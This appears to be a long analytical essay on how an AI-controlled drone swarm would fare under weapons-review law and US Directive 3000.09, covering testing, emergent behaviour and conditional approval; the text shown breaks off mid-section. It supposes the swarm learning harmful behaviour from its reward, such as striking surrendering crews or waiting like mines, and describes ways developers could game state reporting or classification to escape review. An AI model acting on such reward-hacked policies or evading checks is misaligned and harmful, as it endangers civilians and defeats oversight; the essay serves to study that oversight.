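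These bans mostly depend on how a weapon is built, so unpredictable behaviour rarely matters here, but the way the weapon is delivered can. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which more than 100 states have joined, covers munitions designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. If one rocket carried the example swarm over the box and released it, and each drone weighed less than that, a state party would have to consider whether the drones were submunitions. The convention exempts certain munitions whose submunitions each detect and engage a single target, but only if there are fewer than ten of them, so a rocket carrying twenty drones would not qualify. Drones that take off individually from the ground do not raise this question.

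Training could also, in principle, move a weapon from one legal category to another. Suppose the network learned that a drone saves battery by landing beside a road and waiting for a vehicle. The drone could then fit the definition of a mine in a protocol amended in 1996, which restricts munitions placed on or near the ground and designed to explode when a person or vehicle comes close. The developer could reply that nobody designed the drone to do this, but that reply would be much weaker if testers had noticed the behavior and the state had fielded the swarm anyway.

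### Superfluous injury

Article 35 of the Protocol prohibits weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. This rule protects soldiers as well as civilians and concerns the harm a weapon does to the people it hits. The example swarm's warheads are for piercing armour, and the network does not affect the wounds they cause. A swarm with lawful warheads would therefore pass this test about as easily with an unpredictable policy as with a predictable one.

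The network's behaviour matters much more under Article 41, which prohibits attacks on people who have surrendered or who are too badly wounded to defend themselves. A drone might strike a vehicle that another drone has already disabled, while the crew are climbing out with their hands up. The swarm may have learned to do this if the reward gave points for repeated hits on the same wreck. The reviewer should ask for tests in which vehicles stop and burn and their crews climb out, because a simulator that removes each vehicle from the map after the first hit would not reveal the problem.

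### Weapons that are indiscriminate by nature

Article 51(4) contains the most difficult tests for a swarm. Under subparagraph (b), an attack is indiscriminate if it uses a method or means of combat that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". The standard example is the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War, which often landed several kilometres from its aim point.

The commander of the example swarm chooses only a box, a half hour and a class of targets. It is debatable whether that amounts to directing the swarm at a specific military objective. One could argue that it does, because each drone attacks one identified vehicle and what matters is whether the warhead reaches a lawful target. The opposing argument is that the commander directs the swarm only at an area, and a machine chooses what to attack there. On this second point, the ICRC (2026) stresses that because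 the environment triggers an autonomous weapon's strike, the user can't determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when or where.

The first reading seems closer to the treaty, which requires that the weapon can be directed at a military objective and does not specify that a person must choose the individual vehicle. But under this reading the swarm can meet the requirement only if its target class consists of military objectives, and "armoured vehicle" includes other vehicles too. Armies use armoured ambulances, United Nations peacekeepers travel in armoured personnel carriers, and some police forces own such carriers. A swarm that recognised armoured vehicles perfectly could still consistently attack protected ones.

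Error rates also matter. Suppose that one attack in 200 hits something other than an armoured vehicle in open country, and one in ten does near farms. With six attacks per mission, the swarm would make about one mistaken attack every 33 missions in open country and six every ten missions near farms. Article 51(4)(b) sets no maximum error rate, and a weapon that occasionally misses can still be directed at a specific military objective. A reviewer would probably compare these figures with those of the artillery or piloted drones the swarm would replace. On these figures, a reviewer would find it hard to call the swarm indiscriminate in open country but easy to object to its use near farms.

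Subparagraph (c) covers methods and means whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. A biological weapon fails this test because an infection can spread to people whom nobody attacked. The explosions of twenty small warheads don't spread this way, but they can happen in the wrong place, so the answer depends on the box and the half hour. Enforcing both limits would give the reviewer reason to believe that the effects stay bounded. If training alone keeps the drones within those limits, the reviewer needs to know how often they exceed them.

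A related rule, Article 51(5)(a), prohibits bombardments that treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single one. The swarm would arguably comply, because it attacks each vehicle separately. But a commander who draws a box around a whole town because there are tanks somewhere in it comes close to what the rule is meant to prevent.

### Environmental damage and public conscience

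Articles 35(3) and 55 prohibit methods and means of warfare that are intended or expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. All three conditions must be met, so the threshold is high. If each warhead damages everything within 10 metres, twenty of them affect about 6,300 square metres, or 0.04 per cent of the box. Unpredictable choices by the network matter little because the size of the warheads limits the damage from even the worst choice. A grass fire or a ruptured chemical tank could spread the harm much further, but a reviewer can deal with that by restricting where and in what weather commanders use the swarm.

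Lawyers disagree about whether a review must also apply the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in situations that treaties do not cover. According to The Strategist, the ICRC holds that reviewers should consider the clause when no treaty covers a weapon. Buchan thinks state practice supports only a weaker role for it, as an aid to interpreting other rules. If the clause were an independent test, a reviewer might reject a weapon that targets people autonomously, however accurate it was, because it reduces human control over killing. This objection would still partly apply to the example swarm, which targets vehicles, because those vehicles usually have crews.

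### Whether the article implies a duty of predictability

The tests in Article 51(4) depend more than the others on knowing what the swarm will do. Some lawyers reason more generally that nobody can determine whether a weapon's use would be lawful without knowing what happens when someone uses it, so Article 36 must require a certain level of predictability even though it doesn't contain the word. Buchan takes a position of this kind. He thinks technical experts must satisfy reviewers that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure, and that if they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict the system severely or reject it.

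The opposing argument is that predictability is for the commander to judge in each attack. Buchan also provides much of the material for this argument. He notes that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions depend on context, and that commanders usually know the situation best. In his example, a soldier who fires blindly into a wood after hearing a rustle is probably making an indiscriminate attack, but probably not if he is crossing enemy territory and intelligence has reported an ambush being prepared there. A review of the rifle could not distinguish these cases, because they differ only in the circumstances of the attack.

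American practice divides the work in a similar way. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, quotes a US statement that lawyers first evaluate whether the law of war prohibits a new weapon as such, and then review specific operations that use it. Breeze (2023), in written evidence on AI in weapon systems, argues that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that the legal difficulty is in how forces operate them. On this view, the example swarm needs only some lawful use to pass its weapons review, such as attacking a tank column in an empty desert.

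This division works well for a rifle, because the reviewer can presume that the soldier holding it will obey the law. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, question whether the traditional method is still sufficient for autonomous weapons. The commander of the example swarm makes a single decision at launch that must cover every attack in the next thirty minutes. Pollard (2024), in *Regulating armed swarms under international law*, assesses autonomous swarms from the moment of authorisation and concludes that a significant number of deployments would violate the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b), which prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. A commander who doesn't know which vehicles the swarm will find, or who will be near them, has trouble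 estimating either the harm or the advantage.

Pollard's conclusion concerns deployments, so it doesn't mean that a review must reject the weapon. But it does show a weakness in leaving predictability to the commander. A commander at a field headquarters can't run a million simulated missions or examine the network, so any forecast must come from the developers and testers whose evidence the reviewers saw. If the reviewers don't check that evidence, nobody with the means to assess the swarm's predictability will have done so.

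Article 36 is better read as containing no separate requirement of predictability, but the reviewer must be able to predict the swarm's behavior well enough to apply the other rules and to tell commanders when the swarm is safe to use. Many kinds of unpredictability are therefore legally irrelevant, such as whether drone 7 or drone 12 attacks a tank, or whether they approach from the left or the right. The legally relevant facts are which objects the drones hit, when they hit them, and who is nearby.

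It also means that a swarm does not automatically fail the review because its behaviour lacks an explanation. Buchan worries that without a sound technical explanation, a system's good test record may be "more luck than judgement". But as with aspirin, a long record can be enough under familiar conditions, so his worry applies mainly when the state wants to use the swarm somewhere new.

### Evidence and national practice

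The ICRC's 2006 guide is still the main reference for conducting a review. Experts from ten governments commented on its drafts. The Strategist reported in 2019 that an update was coming, but Buchan still cites the 2006 edition. The guide calls for a rigorous, multidisciplinary review that includes military, medical, environmental and weapons expertise.

Buchan quotes SIPRI's Boulanin and Verbruggen as saying that the lawyers who conduct reviews need a good grasp of fields such as computer science and robotics. He sets a slightly lower standard, under which lawyers must understand the training process and test results well enough to work with engineers but do not need to be engineers. Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* summarises an event at which Netta Goussac advised states to start early and pay attention to the context of use and empirical data.

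For the example swarm, useful evidence would include the reward formula, a list of the objects and terrain in the simulator, and the number of mistaken attacks under each set of conditions. The lawyers should also see what happened when testers jammed the radio links or removed drones. A single average accuracy figure would be nearly useless, because it could combine excellent results in the desert with terrible ones in a village.

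The example swarm's weights are frozen, but the group can still show emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that nobody programmed. Buchan's account of the technical risks needs correcting on this point, because it associates emergent behaviour with systems that keep learning during their service life. A lawyer who followed it might ask the developers whether the network learns in use, hear that it doesn't, and wrongly conclude that emergent behaviour is not a concern.

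British practice leaves a lot to the judgement of a small group of lawyers. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *The process adopted by the UK for conducting 'weapon reviews'* (2016), serving military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre in Shrivenham carry out the reviews, and Article 36 prescribes no method or format for them. The lawyers can therefore adapt their questions to a swarm, but they might not ask for simulator data.

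Australia has published more about how it plans to handle autonomy. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) makes compliance with domestic and international law the first of three requirements for using AI. Cyber Daily reports that the policy includes a commitment to review all weapons and means of warfare, which can include AI. The department's older internal rules require staff to involve its lawyers at every formal decision point and prohibit bringing a new or materially modified weapon into service without a legal review.

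Australia's 2024 guide to weapons reviews also extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life. Damian Copeland explains in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) that lawyers first inform the designers of the state's legal obligations. Before the weapon is used in armed conflict, they determine whether it is lawful, and afterwards they monitor whether it remains so. Buchan, however, thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. This disagreement matters most when developers retrain a network.

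Copeland also proposes reviewing an autonomous weapon function by function, since it may perform a function lawfully in one situation but not in another. The example swarm might search a town lawfully but not attack there. This approach helps organise the tests, but it is harder to apply to a learned network than to conventional software. In a conventional program, an engineer can point to the module that handles targeting. In the example swarm, one network produces both the search and the attack, so the lawyers can examine these functions only through the drones' behaviour.

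### Approving the swarm with conditions

A reviewer who finds the example swarm acceptable in open country but dangerous near farms can approve it with conditions instead of rejecting it. The ICRC's guide recommends attaching such conditions to the approval and including them in the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Australia's guide provides for a finding that a weapon is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle carrying a machine gun. The vehicle distinguishes civilians from combatants well at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist for the commander.

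For the example swarm, such an approval might contain these conditions:

- The commander may use it only in open terrain, at least 3 km from any town, village or working farm.
- Surveillance of the whole box must have found no civilians, ambulances or peacekeepers before launch, and it must continue throughout the mission.
- All drones must carry the network version that the testers examined.
- Components outside the network must enforce the box, the half hour and the target class.
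- The drones must stop attacking if fewer than fifteen are still in contact, because the tests did not cover smaller groups.
- An operator must be able to recall the swarm at any time.

Each condition compensates for something the reviewer couldn't establish about the network. The rule about contact is deliberately cautious because a drone can't tell a destroyed neighbour from a jammed one. If a hill split the swarm into two groups of ten, both groups would stop attacking, which wastes a mission but harms nobody.

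The recall condition reflects Article 57, which requires commanders to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, argued at the event summarised by Digital Watch that reviews of autonomous weapons should make sure humans have several ways to control them. The example swarm could still have an operator who can stop it, even though no operator selects its targets.

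Conditions on an approval only work if the people who launch the swarm know them and can check that they are met. An officer in the field can't use an approval that stays in a classified file in the capital, and will struggle to apply a condition such as "open terrain" unless the document defines it. Participants at a 2023 expert meeting, which Buchan cites, stressed that users and their legal advisers need to understand the conditions under which a weapon passed its review. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a later meeting in the same series, which the Australian government convened in Geneva.

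Even a clear condition may be hard to meet. A car travelling at 60 km/h crosses the 4 km box in four minutes, so a survey that found no civilians ten minutes before launch is weak evidence that none will be there midway through a thirty-minute mission. The operator would have to see the car on the surveillance feed and recall the drones in time. If the enemy jams the radio links, the recall order may not arrive, so the reviewer should also require each drone to stop attacking as soon as it loses contact with the operator.

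## What Directive 3000.09 requires

Besides a favourable legal review, an American developer of the example swarm would need to meet the requirements of Directive 3000.09, which calls for rigorous testing of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and senior review of some of them. Several clauses directly address unplanned behaviour. Others seem to assume conventional software, so they are awkward to apply to a trained network.

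### Which text is in force

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The latest version available, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) described the update as still pending in late July, and searches in early December found no newer version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or may not have published the update. Either way, the 2023 text is the best available guide to what a developer has to do.

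The memorandum suggests what an update might change. It directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to keep rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". That would be a demanding standard for the example swarm, because testers would have to include conditions it was not meant to fly in, such as heavy snow.

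The 2023 directive does not require a human operator in the loop. Under its definition, an autonomous weapon can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator after activation, and the directive allows such weapons if they pass the required reviews. Officials sometimes describe the directive inaccurately. One told the news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

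The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define this phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive does not rule out the example swarm, whose commander exercises all of their judgment in one decision at launch.

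### The example swarm in the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for determining whether a weapon needs senior review. It contains four questions, and a "yes" to any of them means the weapon can proceed under the ordinary acquisition rules. For the example swarm, the answers are:

- *Does a previous senior approval cover it, or is it intended only for semi-autonomous use?* No. It is a new weapon, and it selects its own targets.
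- *Is it an operator-supervised system that defends crewed platforms or installations against time-critical or saturation attacks, by engaging equipment rather than people?* No. It goes out looking for vehicles to attack.
- *Is it an operator-supervised system that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels, again by engaging equipment?* No, for the same reason.
- *Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment?* No. It carries explosive warheads.

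The swarm needs senior review, partly because it does not meet the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Such a weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank is not. The commander of the example swarm chooses "armoured vehicles", which is a class, so under the directive the drones select the targets.

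The directive's glossary excludes general classes outright, so the Just Security article understates the point when it argues that the directive's examples "could suggest" that a category such as "any armored vehicle" is too broad. Its criticism that the Pentagon has not explained how narrowly a specific group must be defined is better supported.

### What the senior officials verify

The two rounds of senior review involve slightly different officials, and the second has stricter standards. These are the main differences:

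| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can |
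| Testing | Plans exist for testing under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety measures are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Correction | No separate requirement | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

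The first review may come later than its name implies. In a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, a decision point that follows early work on the technology. In other programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review. By then, a developer could have trained a working prototype of the network. The officials would have some real behaviour to examine, but the team would already have chosen a reward and built a simulator, and might be reluctant to change them.

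The second review is harder to postpone because the Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, whatever the acquisition approach, and expressly includes prototyping efforts. Giving a brigade twenty prototype drones for an exercise would not be fielding, but giving it the same drones to use against an enemy would be, even if everyone still called them prototypes.

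### Selecting one column instead of a class

Suppose reconnaissance finds eight tanks on the northern road, and an operator selects that column as the target. The same twenty drones take off with the same network and still decide among themselves which drone attacks which tank, and when. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon acquire and track targets, prioritise the selected ones and time its own attacks, so the swarm now counts as semi-autonomous and does not need senior review.

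The exemption makes some sense because the operator can check the column for ambulances and the road for houses, and the network has far fewer objects to choose from. But the network is no more predictable. It could still mistake a bus behind the column for a ninth tank, or send four drones at a tank parked beside a house. The exemption fits a missile that homes in on one selected tank better than it fits twenty drones that coordinate in ways no one programmed.

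The exemption applies only if the weapon has no mode in which it is intended to function autonomously. A developer's promise to use the swarm carefully is not enough, and drones whose menu offers both "this column" and "all armoured vehicles" would still need senior review. The programme must document its reasons for claiming the exemption before formal development and again before fielding. Senior commanders may not use the weapon outside the exemption without specific approval. The legal review and the testing requirements in Section 3 of the directive also apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

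Even so, a lot depends on what the developer intends. A network that can recognise the eight tanks in the column can recognise other tanks, and the difference between the two versions of the swarm may be one setting on an operator's tablet. Just Security describes a similar case, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. Their technical abilities could plausibly qualify them as autonomous, but an operator makes the final decision on each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

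The distinction is also harder to draw when the enemy moves. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation detected by reconnaissance twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. At 30 km/h a tank covers 10 km in twenty minutes, so some of the original eight could be outside the 4 km box and other tanks could have driven in. The article leaves open whether the swarm may now search for the tanks one by one. The definitions suggest that it may not, unless the drones have tracked each tank continuously, because a swarm that attacks whatever tanks it finds on the grounds that they might have belonged to the formation is choosing from a class.

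The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also includes homing munitions that lock on after launch, if the force's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. A developer might argue that this covers a swarm launched at an area where reconnaissance has seen only one enemy column. The argument is reasonable for a missile that searches a small patch of ground for a few seconds, but weak for drones that search 16 square kilometres for half an hour.

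### Defensive swarms and urgent need

A defensive swarm could be exempt from senior review even though it selects its own targets. Twenty interceptor drones with a learned policy would qualify for the local defence exemption if they protected an occupied base against a mass drone attack and an operator could stop them in time. They would not have to be stationed at the base. The exemption is reasonable because nobody can approve each interception when fifty drones arrive in a minute, and the targets have no crews. But an interceptor could mistake a passing civilian aircraft for an attacker, and a learned policy does not make that error easier to rule out.

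The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser, because it isn't limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. A developer might try to use it for a swarm that escorts uncrewed supply trucks and attacks any armoured vehicle that threatens them. But the exemption covers only "materiel" targets, and the directive refers readers to a separate military dictionary for the definition of that term. It seems at least debatable whether a crewed tank is purely a materiel target.

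The directive does not cover some weapons, including mines. If the example swarm learned to land beside roads and wait for vehicles, its developer would have an incentive to classify the drones as mines, even though the network would be just as hard to predict.

In "cases of urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review, and the approvals it normally requires, at the request of one of the officials who conduct it. The clause doesn't define urgent need or set a time limit. But the waiver covers only the senior review. A swarm would still have to meet the testing requirements, and the under secretary for research and engineering would still evaluate its developmental tests for the risk of failures. The military departments would also still have to conduct a separate legal review.

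### Functioning as anticipated

Directive 3000.09 requires testing to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Before the example swarm can be tested against this standard, someone has to state what they anticipate it will do, and in how much detail. The swarm might pass if they predict that it will strike most of the armoured vehicles in its box within thirty minutes and hit nothing else. If they also predict which drone will strike which vehicle, it will constantly fail over differences that don't matter.

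The directive does not specify how detailed predictions of the swarm's behavior must be, so the developers should write theirs down before the trials start. Otherwise they can watch what the swarm does and then say they expected it. A useful prediction would cover what matters to a commander, such as how far from a target the explosions occur and what the swarm does when jamming cuts its radio links.

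The reference to adaptive adversaries is also more demanding than it looks, because the opponents must change their tactics in response to the drones. A team of soldiers who see how the drones reacted one day and try something different the next comes much closer to this than a row of inflatable decoys that stays the same in every trial. Adaptation matters for frozen networks because an opponent can learn to exploit a policy that doesn't change. In experiments by Gleave and colleagues, blockers learned to beat a runner with a fixed policy by lying on the ground.

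The directive limits this requirement to countermeasures that are "realistic and practicable". If a swarm leaves wreckage behind on every mission, an enemy could recover a copy of its network and practise against it, so testers should not exclude this countermeasure on the grounds that no enemy has a copy.

### Analysing behaviour that nobody anticipated

Section 3 requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive doesn't define emergent behaviour, and it's hard to plan an analysis of something nobody has anticipated. The most workable reading is that testers have to look for unexpected behaviour and study any they find, though the clause doesn't require the swarm to be free of it.

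In a learned swarm almost every group pattern is emergent, including useful ones such as spreading out to search, so the word "unanticipated" determines which patterns need investigation. Suppose the developers list the patterns they know about, and the testers then notice one that isn't on the list, in which two drones usually hang back until the others have attacked. The testers should work out when this happens and whether it could lead to an unintended engagement. It may be harmless if the two drones are acting as a reserve, but it could be a war crime if they are waiting to strike the crews as they climb out of their vehicles.

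The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms on new input data, to correct unintended behaviour discovered in service. In the auction described in the first section, an engineer could add a line of code that forbids attacks on a vehicle that is already burning. With a learned policy, engineers would probably have to add burning vehicles to the simulator, change the reward and retrain, which could also alter behaviour that the testers had approved.

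### Operating states and the transition matrix

The directive's clauses on changes made after initial operational testing are the ones that fit a learned policy worst. After such a change, testing must identify any new "operating states". Each new or revised state then gets its own additional tests, as directed by the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation. Changes to the "state transition matrix" may require another operational test of the whole system.

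The Department of Defense defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". The matrix characterises the system's ability to move from one state to another. For a drone with hand-written rules and five modes, it could look like this, with 1 for a permitted change and 0 for a forbidden one:

| From / to | Search | Track | Attack | Relay | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
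| Search | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Track | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attack | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Return | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 0 in the first row means that a drone can't go straight from searching to attacking, because it has to track the vehicle first. If a software update turned that 0 into a 1, the testers would know exactly what had changed and could design trials for it. If the update added a sixth mode, such as waiting on the ground, the matrix would grow from 25 entries to 36, and the testers could review the 11 new entries.

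The example swarm's network has no such modes. The definition of an operating state is loose enough to allow several substitutes, but each has a serious drawback.

The testers could use the drone's raw readings as its state, since the definition allows a vector. Suppose there are ten readings, such as height, speed and battery level, and the testers round each to one of ten values. A single drone then has 10¹⁰ possible states, and its matrix has 10²⁰ entries. Almost every flight would visit states that no earlier flight had visited, and testing each state separately would be impossible.

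A developer could also count only hardware status, such as whether the warhead is armed and whether the radio link is working. This gives a small matrix that contains almost no information about the policy. If engineers replaced the network with one that behaves completely differently, every entry would stay the same, and the developer could truthfully report that the new version had no new operating states.

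Testers could also infer modes from what the drones do. They might label a drone as attacking whenever it descends below 80 metres towards a vehicle, then count how often each label follows another. This is probably the most informative of these substitutes, but the modes would depend on the testers' choices. If they moved the line to 60 metres, some drones labelled as attacking would be labelled as tracking instead, even though the weapon had not changed. A count of zero would also be weaker evidence, because a change of mode that never appeared in the trials may still be possible.

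Labelling each drone separately also leaves out the coordination, because whether drone 7 starts to attack depends on what drone 12 is doing. A matrix for the whole swarm could use the number of drones in each of the five modes. With the 10,626 possible splits counted earlier, it would have about 113 million entries and still omit the drones' positions.

A better solution is to add a component outside the network that gives the swarm real modes, which might be weapons locked, search only, attack permitted and recall. An engineer can write down every permitted change between these modes, and testers can check each one. The matrix would then describe real mode changes in the weapon, but testers would still need to check the network's behavior under many different conditions while attacks are permitted.

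### Stopping or asking the operator

A weapon has to complete its engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it has to end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

An attack takes time, so a drone can start one within the time and area limits and finish it outside them. Suppose a drone begins a nine-second dive at a vehicle that is 100 metres inside the permitted area and driving towards the boundary at 60 km/h. The vehicle covers 150 metres during the dive, so it will be outside the area on impact. A dive that starts five seconds before the half-hour limit will end four seconds after it. The swarm therefore has to predict where and when each attack will end, and abort or ask the operator if either is outside the limits. If jamming prevents it from asking, it has to abort.

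When one drone in a swarm stops its attack on a vehicle, its neighbours may treat the vehicle as unclaimed, and a slightly closer drone may attack it instead. If the first drone stopped because it detected a child beside the vehicle, the order to stop has to apply to the vehicle and reach all twenty drones.

Constraints that depend on recognising something are harder still, because the clause then protects only as well as the drones can perceive. A drone can check its position against a geofence, but if it fails to notice a child, it has no reason to stop or ask the operator.

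### Technology that people can explain

The directive requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are, to an "appropriate" degree, "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", in proportion to what could go wrong. The requirement applies to technologies and data sources rather than to individual decisions, and it might not exclude an opaque network. An engineer who can explain the reward, the simulator and the training method might satisfy it without being able to explain why a particular drone attacked.

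The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, support this milder reading. They call for relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and how developers built it, and for auditable methods and documentation. A stricter reviewer could reply that people can't properly audit a weapon whose individual attacks they can't explain. The principles also leave open which personnel are relevant. An engineer might need to understand the training method, while an operator might only need to know when the swarm becomes unreliable.

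The directive also requires the operator's screen to be readily understandable, for example by clearly showing which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. For the example swarm, the screen could show the box, the target class and the time remaining, and warn the operator when too few drones are in contact. It couldn't reliably show which vehicle each drone will attack next, because that may change several times before the attack.

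### How much risk is acceptable

The directive sets no number for "sufficient confidence", so the amount of evidence a developer needs depends heavily on the officials conducting the review. The directive does make the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so the Pentagon may have figures elsewhere.

The directive repeatedly calls for minimising the probability and consequences of failures. Under its glossary, this means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, so the directive does not require the lowest possible risk. The glossary expressly excludes avoiding all risk by never engaging targets.

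Suppose the example swarm has two settings. One strikes all six armoured vehicles on an average mission and hits something else once every 33 missions. The other requires more certainty before firing, strikes only four of the six, and hits something else once every 200 missions. The directive prohibits neither setting. The officials would have to decide whether striking two more vehicles per mission justifies roughly six times as many mistakes, and they could reasonably decide differently for an empty desert than for farmland.

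They would also need to agree on what counts as a mistake. An unintended engagement is force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. If a commander orders attacks on all armoured vehicles in an area, a strike on a tank they didn't know about can still be intended. A strike on an armoured ambulance is unintended, even though it is an armoured vehicle. Testers who only check whether each object was an armoured vehicle would count both strikes as successes.

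### Proposals to change the rules

Bondar and Mande of CSIS propose that the directive should count orchestration software, which coordinates many machines, as a weapon. The directive currently excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. This exclusion matters little for the example swarm, because its network is on board the armed drones. Installing a learned policy on drones that humans used to pilot would still require senior review, because the directive covers modifications that turn a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

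The proposal would matter more if the software ran on a server at headquarters and assigned targets to drones from several manufacturers. Each drone might then look like a simple weapon that follows instructions, while the software selected the targets. Just Security raises a similar worry about weapons that form part of a connected mesh. It is difficult to define orchestration narrowly enough that software for planning fuel deliveries doesn't also count as a weapon.

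Congress may write much of the directive into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put such rules into its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would need human supervision, a way for people to intervene and a fail-safe that allows manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help reviewers of later swarms.

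The draft also requires systems to keep records of their target selection data and logic. The example swarm could easily record the data, but its network has no written logic to record. The closest equivalent would be to store each drone's inputs and the exact network version, so that investigators could rerun the calculation and confirm what the network did, though not necessarily why.

According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text largely tracks the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill copies the clauses on unanticipated emergent behaviour, new operating states and the transition matrix almost word for word. If they became law, the Pentagon could no longer fix their poor fit with learned networks by reissuing its own directive.

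The bill would improve on the directive by requiring the first review before prototyping or formal development, when the reward is still easy to change. Its testing rules could be weaker, however. Read literally, they apply only to systems that the bill's general policy covers, so they would not apply to supervised defensive weapons, which the bill exempts from that policy. The directive requires testing for those weapons as well. The bill also sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment" based on how dangerous a failure would be, without specifying what the human has to do.

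The rules are not yet law. The House passed its own version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A Senate vote to take up the committee's version failed, with 50 in favour and 46 against. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) attributes the opposition in both chambers mainly to Democrats' objections to the war in Iran, so the votes are poor evidence of what Congress thinks about autonomous weapons. On 18 September, *POGO's FY27 NDAA Recommendations, Revisited* (Project On Government Oversight) reported that the two chambers were about to negotiate a common text. Searches since mid-November have found no final version.

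### Pressure on the people who test and approve

The committee's draft would make the director of operational test and evaluation responsible for ensuring that these weapons function as anticipated. The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, though Congress could reject the cut. The military departments conduct much of the testing themselves, but the director's office approves the operational test plans for major programmes and decides which new operating states need further tests. If Congress accepted the cut, the department developing a swarm would face less independent checking of its results.

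The Pentagon also wants drones quickly. A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters and build cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers. In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also issued a corrected version of another memo, which aims to reform the lengthy approval processes for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

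Some of this impatience is reasonable, because a slow review can leave soldiers without a weapon they need. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about another revision because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears the Pentagon will change its policy without thinking through the consequences.

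If a programme entered formal development in December 2026 and wanted the example swarm ready by the target date for the command, it would have about ten months to finish training, run trials, complete the legal review and obtain the second senior approval. The target date is not a deadline for any particular weapon. A programme that fell behind could ask for the urgent-need waiver, which would save the time spent on senior review but not the time needed for testing.

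## What live trials can and cannot show

A programme with ten months to get the example swarm ready would have to decide early how many times to fly it. Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" without giving a number, so the testers would have to choose an acceptable failure rate and work out how many flights would show that the swarm fails less often than that.

### Counting failure-free missions

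Each thirty-minute mission counts as one trial, and it fails if it includes any unintended engagement. If missions are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability of n missions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.
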